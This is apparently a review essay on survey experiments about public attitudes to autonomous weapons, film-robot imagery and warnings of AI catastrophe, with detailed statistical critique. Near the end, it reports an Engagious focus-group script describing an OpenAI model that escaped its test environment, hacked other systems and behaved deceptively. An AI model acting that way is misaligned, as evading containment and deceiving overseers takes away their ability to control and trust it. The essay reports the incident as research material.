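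The experiment also tested an argument that campaigners often make against autonomous weapons, that nobody will answer for the deaths they cause. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be accountable for unlawful killings. The added assurance of accountability made no detectable difference compared with the group that read only about equal risks. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone.

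The other argument is that a machine violates human dignity when it kills. A month later, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 836 of the original respondents how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also asked about a fictional machine that would execute prisoners. People more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

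This is a correlation, and it is partly built into the measure, because anyone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has nearly stated an objection to autonomous weapons already. Concern about dignity also mattered less when the autonomous drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human and being killed by a computer, although 41% thought that killing by computer was less ethical. Some people appear to have a moral objection that they wouldn't express in terms of dignity, such as the respondent who wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't."

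Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, also found both kinds of opponent in two waves of a large American election survey. They concluded that moral conviction was common but that some opposition depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Their earlier working paper, *Morally Opposed?* (2020), distinguishes people who object instinctively to machines that kill from those who would judge them by their results. Evidence of greater accuracy should persuade many in the second group but few in the first, which is consistent with the third of respondents who insisted on a pilot.

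### Enemies, rivals and operators

Mentioning insurgents in the Nigerian scenario might have raised support for the autonomous drone, as Millar and Moon would have predicted. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested for such an effect in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by making the enemy either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 summary of the results from Peace Research Center Prague, reports that the type of enemy had no significant effect, while information about the risk of misidentification had similar effects in all four countries. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

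This makes it less likely that anger at terrorists explains the American results. It doesn't fully rule out emotional priming, because an aggressive state may also make people angry. The results from four countries matter more for the finding about accuracy, which was previously based only on Americans recruited through a single website.

People may also accept a weapon they dislike because other countries are building it. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found in an experiment that respondents who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons supported them more. The study attributes this to concern about security. That explanation fits the news about rivals better than the news about allies, which might instead make the weapons seem normal or respectable.

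Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to keep up and also want a treaty that would make keeping up unnecessary. Greater support for developing the weapons therefore does not imply opposition to a ban. A frightening article about a rival's killer robots could raise concern and increase support for building such weapons without changing support for international limits.

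In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied how much of the decision the machine made. In three experiments with a representative American sample, they measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for an operator after a mistake killed civilians. Greater autonomy hardly affected trust in the system's reliability, but it reduced both the blame people placed on the operator and what the researchers call interpersonal trust.

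The result on reliability seems to conflict with the survey in which people expected far more errors from the autonomous drone, but the method may explain the difference. Rosendorf and his co-authors asked the same people to estimate the risk for both drones, which encourages a comparison. In an experiment where each person reads about only one level of autonomy, participants have nothing to compare it with. Most news stories also describe one weapon at a time, so readers may not think about its accuracy unless the article raises the subject.

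Telling people that officers would be accountable didn't make them choose the autonomous drone, but people blame the operator less when the machine has more control. Arguments about accountability could therefore matter more after a disaster than before one.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, suggests that the human role matters to people well beyond the United States. Support fell as the machine's role grew, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions were related mainly to opinions of that use. For military AI as a whole, belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support. These are correlations, but they suggest that people's experience with chatbots may influence their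 views of targeting programs more than the phrase "killer robots" does.

### Names, facts and pictures

Information about accuracy had a far larger effect than the name. The odds ratio of 10.2 for accuracy is equivalent, by a standard conversion, to a Cohen's d of about 1.3, while Carpenter's results make an effect much above 0.2 unlikely for the name. Horowitz's scenarios and the experiment about rivals show that beliefs about need also matter, though probably less than accuracy.

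The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of labels, because Carpenter replaced one phrase with another that meant much the same, while the drone experiment gave people a direct reason to change their choice. Newspapers can rarely offer such a reason, because reliable figures comparing the errors of autonomous and piloted weapons in the same kind of battle are hard to find. Readers without those figures have to rely on what they already believe about machines.

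Names can matter more when they refer to different weapons. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) surveyed 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected deaths had the strongest influence, but when the other details were the same, people also preferred conventional weapons to chemical ones, and chemical ones to nuclear ones. The study didn't include autonomous weapons. Most people know something about the history of chemical and nuclear weapons, and if autonomous weapons acquire a comparable history, their name could affect opinion more than it did in 2013.

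None of the completed experiments described here tested pictures. A picture might change opinion even where a name didn't, since Powell and colleagues found that a picture alone could shift support for a military intervention when an article alone hardly did. A film still might also change opinion by affecting how accurate people think the weapons are. It isn't clear whether the weapons would seem more or less accurate, because stories about robot uprisings are mostly about machines that attack people on purpose rather than by mistake.

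An experiment by Paul Lushenko and his co-authors comes closest to testing the effect of imagery. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes their survey of representative samples of Americans and Israelis about drone strikes. The survey varies whether words or pictures present the targets, and whether a human operator or a machine makes the decision. Lushenko expected pictures that reduce people to objects to affect support more than words that liken them to animals, but he had no results to report when he wrote.

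His pictures show the people a drone might kill, not the drone. They could be used to test whether people accept a strike more readily when the target appears as a shape on a screen, but not whether an image of a red-eyed robot makes them less willing to accept it.

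## Experiments that changed the picture or showed a film

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the claims about killer-robot pictures fairly directly in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They showed some people a picture of the Terminator and others a smart speaker, a friendly robot or no picture, then compared their support for AI. No other published experiment appears to have varied the pictures beside a text about AI in this way.

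In March 2020, a polling organisation surveyed 1,936 American adults from a panel designed to represent the whole country. All of them read a short definition of AI. Some then read a social progress frame, in which unnamed people say that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read a Pandora's box frame, in which AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

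The researchers also assigned each person at random to one of four sets of pictures:

- no picture (461 people)
- a photograph of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant (453)
- two real personal robots with a mildly human look (474)
- a Terminator, the logo of Skynet, and Ultron, the hostile AI in a 2015 *Avengers* film (548)

The experiment paired four texts with four sets of pictures, making 16 combinations with about 120 people in each. Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

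| Text | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither frame | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both frames | 473 | 2.55 |

People who read the progress sentence supported AI slightly more than people who read the Pandora's box sentence (Cohen's d = 0.17). Neither group differed reliably from people who read no framing sentence.

The pictures had no significant main effect (F = 1.39, p = .25). F compares the differences between groups with those expected by chance, so a value near 1 means the groups differed about as much as they would by chance. But the pictures and texts interacted significantly (F = 2.55, p = .01), meaning that the effect of the pictures depended on the text.

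### What the experiment could have missed

A finding of "no significant effect" is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of a plausible size. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

The calculation starts from how widely individual answers spread. In this experiment the standard deviation within groups was about 0.906, and each set of pictures had about 480 viewers. The average of a group that size would typically miss the true average by:

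0.906 ÷ √480 ≈ 0.041

A comparison of two such groups involves two errors of this kind, so the typical error in the difference is larger:

0.041 × √2 ≈ 0.058

A difference has to be about 1.96 times this error to count as statistically significant. To pass that threshold in four experiments out of five, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the error:

2.8 × 0.058 ≈ 0.16

The experiment could therefore easily have missed an average effect smaller than about 0.16 points (a Cohen's d of about 0.18). If film robots affected support for AI only as much as the average picture in Seo's meta-analysis (0.11), an experiment like this one would miss the effect about six times in ten. The result is good evidence that a Terminator does not change the average reader's support for AI by half a point, but it can't rule out a change of a tenth of a point.

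An average near zero may also hide opposite reactions. The researchers checked whether the results varied with gender, education, age, party and religious attendance. They found that pictures affected men and women differently, but don't report who reacted in which direction. In 15 tests for interactions with these characteristics, they found five, when chance alone would produce about one. Some of the differences between readers are therefore probably real, but it would take a new experiment to establish which.

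### The Terminator and the end of humanity

Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the progress sentence with the pictures of Echo and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box sentence with the film robots. The standard deviations in these two groups were 0.78 and 0.90, or about 0.84 combined, so:

d = (2.70 − 2.22) ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.57

That is much larger than most effects in research on pictures, but it overstates the effect of the pictures. The two groups also read opposite sentences, so the gap includes the effect of the text. The two were the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With groups this size, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither texts nor pictures had any effect. Chance probably explains some of the 0.48-point gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

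A fairer estimate compares people who read the same sentence. Among those who read the Pandora's box sentence, the published averages imply that support was about 2.5 for people who saw another set of pictures or none, and 2.22 for those who saw the film robots. The difference is about a quarter of a point, or a Cohen's d of 0.3. For the progress sentence, the same calculation puts support only 0.14 points higher among people who saw the pictures of Echo and Siri, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both estimates are rough because the researchers gave exact averages for only two of the 16 combinations, and the first is probably too high because it starts from the group with the lowest support.

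This pattern fits a limited version of the alarm hypothesis, in which a Terminator image strengthens a warning in the text but has little effect without one. It fits the dismissal hypothesis less well. If the film robots had made the end of humanity seem ridiculous, people who saw them beside the warning should have supported AI more than people who read the warning without them. The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody asked participants whether they found the danger believable.

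Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching text helps people interpret a picture whose meaning would otherwise be unclear. They had asked whether texts and pictures would interact, but had not predicted which combinations would stand out. The highest and lowest averages fell where their explanation would put them, but there was a fair chance of that even if only the text mattered. In that case, the highest average would be in one of the four progress groups and the lowest in one of the four Pandora's box groups. The chance that the highest had friendly pictures (two of the four sets) and the lowest had film robots (one of the four) would be one in eight.

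Bingaman and colleagues also cite Powell and colleagues' experiment in support of their explanation, although it found no interaction between text and picture.

### Support for AI is not worry about AI

None of the three questions measured how worried people were or how soon they thought governments should act, and a person can fear AI but still want her own country to develop it. The question about a ban comes closest to measuring policy support, but it covered AI as a whole. Someone who would reject a ban on voice assistants might accept one on weapons that choose their own targets. The researchers also averaged the three answers, so readers can't tell whether the pictures affected views on a ban more than views on funding.

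Even the least supportive group averaged slightly above 2, the middle of the scale, after reading about the end of humanity and seeing three symbols of it.

The experiment is more relevant to catastrophic risk than to autonomous weapons, because the Pandora's box sentence mentioned human extinction and none of the texts mentioned weapons. But that sentence also mentioned "many dangers" and disrupted lives, so the low support in the group that read it may have little to do with extinction.

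The researchers also report an average score of 2.65 for the whole sample, with a standard deviation of 0.74. This is inconsistent with their group results, because an overall average can't be higher than the highest group average, which was 2.59 among the four text groups. Their detailed results table implies an overall average of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.91, which fit the groups. The error is therefore probably in the summary figures, not the tests, but a reader who used 0.74 to calculate effect sizes would overstate them by about a fifth.

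The experiment's date also matters, because in March 2020 few participants could have held a long conversation with an AI. Bingaman and colleagues thought that the pictures might have had no effect by themselves because people were unfamiliar with AI. If that is right, repeating the experiment today could produce a different result, though it's hard to predict in which direction. People who use a chatbot every day may find a picture of the Terminator beside a story about AI more obviously irrelevant, or they may find the story's warning easier to believe.

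### The pictures people bring with them

Brewer had earlier supervised a master's thesis on the same two frames, Obozintsev's *From Skynet to Siri* (2018). Obozintsev gave 176 students one of four versions of a New York Times column about gadgets that recognise emotions, changing only the words. One version described better medical treatment, another described insurers charging more to customers who seemed depressed, a third included both, and the fourth included neither.

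Neither frame affected how afraid the students felt, how safe they considered AI, or how much they worried that it could threaten human existence. The only significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the article more credible. However, she ran three tests on each of about a dozen outcomes, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance alone.

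Her experiment was too small to detect effects below about 0.4, which is fairly large. The column was also a mild test of a Pandora's box frame, since it described an insurer spying on customers rather than human extinction. Obozintsev acknowledges that the content may have been too tame and that she didn't check whether students had read it.

After the students had read the column, Obozintsev asked them what they thought of when they heard about AI. Most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies", although the column was about phones and game consoles.

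Many of the 461 people in Bingaman and colleagues' no-picture group may have imagined a film robot anyway, in which case showing one to other people would have added little. The same problem makes any no-picture group harder to interpret. Horowitz had the same worry about neutral survey questions on autonomous weapons.

The pictures of Echo and Siri partly test this idea. If people dislike AI because they normally imagine a hostile robot, a picture of a familiar product should replace that image and raise their support. On average, the pictures had no detectable effect. Either the imagined robot isn't what lowers support, or a glance at a picture isn't enough to replace it.

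### What a whole film can do

A film gives viewers characters and a plot as well as pictures, and it holds their attention for far longer. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films. In *Robot and Frank*, a household robot looks after an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he is building a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

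| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Effect of the robot film, same day | Effect about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of having a clear idea of service robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use such robots | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The effect on clarity was large and hardly faded. In most experiments on AI and the media, participants answer questions within minutes of seeing the material, so a lasting effect is unusual evidence that fiction can shape what people imagine. The effects on willingness to use a robot were small enough to be due to chance, but with 56 students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its true size was at least about 0.7 points.

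Appel and colleagues argue that the film did increase acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of robots felt that robots fitted better with their own principles and lives, and those who felt this way were more willing to use one. The researchers assigned only the films at random, so these links are correlations. The last link is also nearly circular, because saying that using care robots fits your principles is almost the same as saying that you would use one.

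The effect on clarity is relevant to the misdirection hypothesis. Appel and colleagues asked students whether they felt they had a clear idea of service robots, not whether that idea was correct. *Robot and Frank* shows a plausible use for a robot, so the students' feeling may have been justified. Someone who has watched *The Terminator* may feel equally sure of what an autonomous weapon is and be wrong. Asking viewers to pick out the autonomous weapons from a set of photographs would reveal the mistake.

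Fiction does not always make machines more frightening. Appel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet did. They acknowledge that a film about a dangerous technology might have the opposite effect, and the film in their own study was about a friendly robot.

### Story or spectacle

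Research on political fiction suggests the story matters more than the violent pictures in it. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which Americans read passages and watched clips from dystopian series such as *The Hunger Games*, where young people rebel against a cruel government. Participants then rated, from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always"), how justified various actions would be against a government people saw as unjust.

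Across the three experiments, people who saw *The Hunger Games* gave violent protest an average rating of 27, compared with 21 among people who saw nothing. For armed rebellion, the averages were 27 and 20. Ratings of peaceful civil disobedience hardly differed, nor did trust in politicians. The fiction therefore seems to have changed a specific judgement that its plot encourages, rather than people's general view of politics.

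Jones and Paris also tried to separate the effect of the plot from that of the violence. In the second experiment, some participants watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films. According to the researchers' essay, republished by Critical Flame as *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, these scenes did not make people more willing to justify radical action. In the third, some participants read about and watched real protests in Thailand, where police used tear gas and water cannons. They rated both violent protest and armed rebellion at 23, about the same as people who saw nothing (25 and 24). Those who saw *The Hunger Games* rated them at 30 and 29.

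The third experiment is less conclusive than the pooled results. Each group had fewer than 100 people, and the five-point differences between *The Hunger Games* and no media could be due to chance. The comparison with the Thai protests was statistically significant for violent protest but not, by the usual standard, for armed rebellion. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the direction they predicted.

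If Jones and Paris are right that the narrative is what persuades people, a single still from *The Terminator*, which has no plot, could influence opinion mainly by reminding people of a story they already know. It should have little effect on people who have never seen the films. Participants who had already read or seen *The Hunger Games* responded about as strongly as those who hadn't, although the estimate is imprecise. People may therefore still respond to reminders of *The Terminator* after decades of films.

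Their experiments concerned governments and political violence, so they don't show whether people fear machines, but they do suggest that invented stories can sometimes persuade more than real events. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar result for written stories about AI harm. The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the others came from news reports. But a nerve agent is also more dramatic than most AI harms in the news, so the subject may explain the difference better than the story being invented.

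### A face for a chatbot

A more recent experiment changed an AI system's picture together with its conversational style. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) asked 868 people in Germany to chat with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Half chatted with "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm style. The others chatted with "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a terse, factual style.

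People who chatted with Kai had a stronger sense of being with someone and felt more of a personal connection. These feelings were linked to more favourable opinions of the bot. The name, picture and style all changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the avatar contributed.

Silva Luna and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 862 people read an article about a medical chatbot. They varied only the wording, and this time a machine-like description, which stressed precision and objectivity, increased trust. So a human appearance may increase trust in an AI that people talk to but not in one they read about. Critics of humanoid robots in the news are concerned with readers, which makes the article experiment the closer comparison, but it did not test pictures.

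Both experiments used an online panel whose members often answered carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That rule would have removed about three quarters of the participants, so they relaxed it before analysing the data. Careless answers tend to hide real effects, so these cues may have somewhat larger effects than those measured.

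### *Slaughterbots* and the missing comparison

Campaigners have made their own fiction about autonomous weapons. *Slaughterbots*, the short film that Russell promoted, shows small drones massacring civilians. It came out on 13 November 2017, and a sequel followed on 30 November 2021, according to the campaign page *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*. The first film would make a good test of fiction about weapons because it combines a story with realistic pictures and has a political aim.

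No published experiment appears to have tested either film's effect on viewers. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), a critical article from the American think tank CNAS, reported that the first film had over two million views within weeks and had led to dozens of news stories. It concluded, "As a piece of propaganda, it works great." The views and news stories don't show that the film changed opinions, and many viewers may have watched because they already opposed the weapons.

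A simple test would randomly assign people to watch the film, read an account of the same events, or watch an unrelated film. Because the first two groups would know the same story, any difference between them would come from the film's pictures and performances. Asking all three groups about their worry, sense of urgency and views on a ban, then repeating the questions two weeks later, would show whether the film's effect lasted.

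There also appears to be no experiment from 2022 to 2026 that varied the pictures in news stories about autonomous weapons or AI catastrophe. Researchers have continued to vary words. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with different reading packets, including a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to society. One reason for the gap may be that, as Nadibaidze observed in 2024, people who debate autonomous weapons have rarely thought much about pictures of them.

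To compare the two subjects directly, researchers would need at least four groups. Two would read an article about autonomous weapons, one with a film still and the other with a photograph of real equipment. The other two would read an article about AI catastrophe with the same choice of pictures. The still would have to suit both articles, because matching a picture to its text might strengthen the effect. In 64 American news stories that Obozintsev examined, references to *The Terminator* typically appeared in discussions of autonomous weapons, while references to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appeared in discussions of machines that sound or think like people. A Terminator still might therefore seem to work better for weapons only because it fits that article better. Using stills from both films would help to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of a good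 match.

Such an experiment would also have to be large. If a still from a film raised worry by 0.2 standard deviations beside one article and by 0.1 beside the other, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than six times the size of Bingaman and colleagues' sample, but slightly smaller than the sample Voelkel and colleagues used to test ten climate messages.

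## Experiments with warnings of AI catastrophe

Researchers have tested written warnings about AI more often than pictures. The largest of these tests examined the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, a version of the misdirection hypothesis that concerns words instead of pictures. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

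*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

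Participants rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophe and present-day harm. In May and June, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
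| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

(Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, because some results would otherwise look significant by luck.)

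The headlines made AI seem about a quarter of a point more capable of causing catastrophe on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was less certain and about half as large relative to the scale's length.

Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, not how worried they were, although people often summarise this result as an increase in fear. Hoes and Gilardi later recognised that the wording could mix up different judgements, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

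People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because anyone who took human extinction literally should have rated its impact far above that of biased software. Some people may have rated the impact of catastrophe lower because they didn't expect it to happen, or may have been thinking of something milder than extinction.

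### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Most of the results are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In February, the extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harm. In May, however, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in June. The published p-value for June implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the true effect that month could plausibly be between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4.

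The May and June results differ by more than chance would normally produce. Half of the May sample was British, and each participant in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in June rated all of them. Either difference might have affected the results. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text of their article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title.

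*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treated the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments also tested only whether individuals become distracted. A person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a newspaper can fit two stories in the same space or a regulator can give two jobs to the same official. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and political agendas.

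*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the argument that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Each step of this argument needs its own evidence. Even if investment rose at the same time as the warnings, the warnings may not have caused it. ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, which could then have led to the warnings. Evidence would also be needed that the extra money took anything away from work on present harms.

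According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who worry about extinction have long feared the opposite, that campaigning on everyday problems would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether.

### A whole article instead of a headline

Longer messages can have larger effects. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other described what could go wrong in the same areas, such as surveillance, harm by unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

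The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 11% of the scale's length, and the positive one raised it by 0.24 points. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the single Pandora's box sentence lowered support by about 2% of the length of their scale. The number of arguments in the article probably explains part of the difference, but the experiments were also four years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

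Support for federal regulation changed less than enthusiasm for AI did. It rose by 0.21 points among people who read the negative article and showed no reliable change among those who read the positive one.

Comparisons with the control group call for caution because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to people who had no article to read. The final groups contained 1,330 people in the control condition, 877 who read the negative article and 829 who read the positive one. If the groups started out equal, each article group lost more than a third of its people, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. The comparison between the two articles, which showed a 0.91-point gap in support, is more reliable because both groups faced the same rule. The published text also gives identical figures for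 support and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a copying error.

The negative article was mainly about everyday harms, so it is weak evidence about the effects of extinction warnings. Most tests of longer extinction warnings come from people who want the public to hear those warnings.

### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to reduce such risks by informing the public, tested seven real news items in April 2023. Fifty Americans read or watched each one. They estimated, before and after, the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

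| News item | Change in average estimate (percentage points) | Change in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | about +11 | +1.3 |
| CNN | about +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | about +9 | +1.3 |
| The Economist | about +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News video | about +8 | +0.7 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | about +4 | +0.9 |

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. After The Economist's item, 52% either mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list, compared with about 30% after the Fox News items. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more, which may be true, but each outlet ran a different story, and with 50 people a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

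Video had no consistent advantage over print either. The Fox News video raised the estimated chance of extinction more than the Fox News article did, while the article raised concern slightly more. In an earlier round in December 2022, with 500 Americans and Dutch people, awareness rose more after videos than after articles. But the videos and articles were again different stories, so the moving images may not explain the difference.

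A bigger problem is that these tests had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing a warning in between. People who have just read about extinction from AI can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see when they are asked again to list possible causes of extinction. Answering the first set of questions may itself make them think harder about AI. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects from the effect of the news item.

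Suppose that readers of a warning go from 5.0 to 6.3 on a scale of concern, while people who read about gardening go from 5.0 to 5.5 because the questions themselves made them think. The effect of the warning is then:

(6.3 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = 0.8

Without the second group, a researcher would report 1.3. Such an estimate could be too low if people who read about gardening became less concerned, but the pressure to give the expected answer usually makes it too high. The Observatory's awareness score was also biased upward because it counted people who moved AI down their list as unaffected, so random changes of mind could raise the score but never lower it.

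A survey at Harvard in March 2026 had the same weakness. Nate Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI could end humanity, and then the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reported that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

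The change in the median looks large because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their answer. The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

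The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the average among the 10 self-described experts fell by 4 because two of them lowered their estimates. This makes it less likely that everyone was just being polite to the speaker. But newcomers may be easier to sway by social pressure as well as by argument, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that an anonymous poll can't remove that pressure.

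A comparison message helps show how much of a response comes from the argument itself. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey of Americans, people rated how compelling they found each argument for AI risk. Every argument received an average rating between 2 and 3, as did the control argument. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed these ratings to the content of the AI risk arguments.

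When the survey added counterarguments, people's estimates shifted towards less worry instead of more. AI Impacts suggested following each counterargument with a reply. Soares could reply to Kestin's objections in person, which may be one reason his audience still moved towards his view. News stories often quote a sceptic without including a reply, so a one-sided warning in a survey probably has more effect than the same warning in a balanced article.

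### Named victims and real incidents

A catastrophe that has never happened is hard to picture, and the study that produced the nerve-agent story in the previous section tested whether a named victim would help. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. For each topic, the researchers wrote one version about a single victim and another with statistics on how many people the danger could affect.

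Concern rose after every story, but that is another before-and-after comparison. The randomised comparison between versions found a much smaller effect, with stories about one person raising concern by 0.06 points more. The difference was statistically significant (p = .016) but tiny on any ordinary rating scale. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and the researchers attribute the difference to this. Making extinction vivid in this way requires inventing a victim, which is easier for a chemical attack than for a slow loss of human control.

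Making a danger feel personal may not change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after a future event. They tested it on cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and cyberattacks against satellites (894 participants). Writing their own story made both problems feel closer to people than reading an expert's story did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Support for policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

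The researchers had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. In both experiments, writing a story also tended to increase the feeling of closeness more among people who had known less about the problem. AI catastrophe is no longer an obscure subject, so the satellite result may overstate the effect of writing stories about it.

Real incidents can also make a danger more believable, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a message from moment to moment. In July, conservative and liberal groups heard an argument that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Similarly, the appeal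 to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments in AI Impacts' survey.

In August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants also began to mention films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

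This is only suggestive evidence against the dismissal hypothesis, although people were thinking of the *Terminator* films and taking the danger more seriously at the same time. The August script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which invited the comparison, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The focus groups were also small and had no control group. A fair test would give randomly chosen people the same account of the incident with or without a reference to a film.

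### Fear, hope and the choice of remedy

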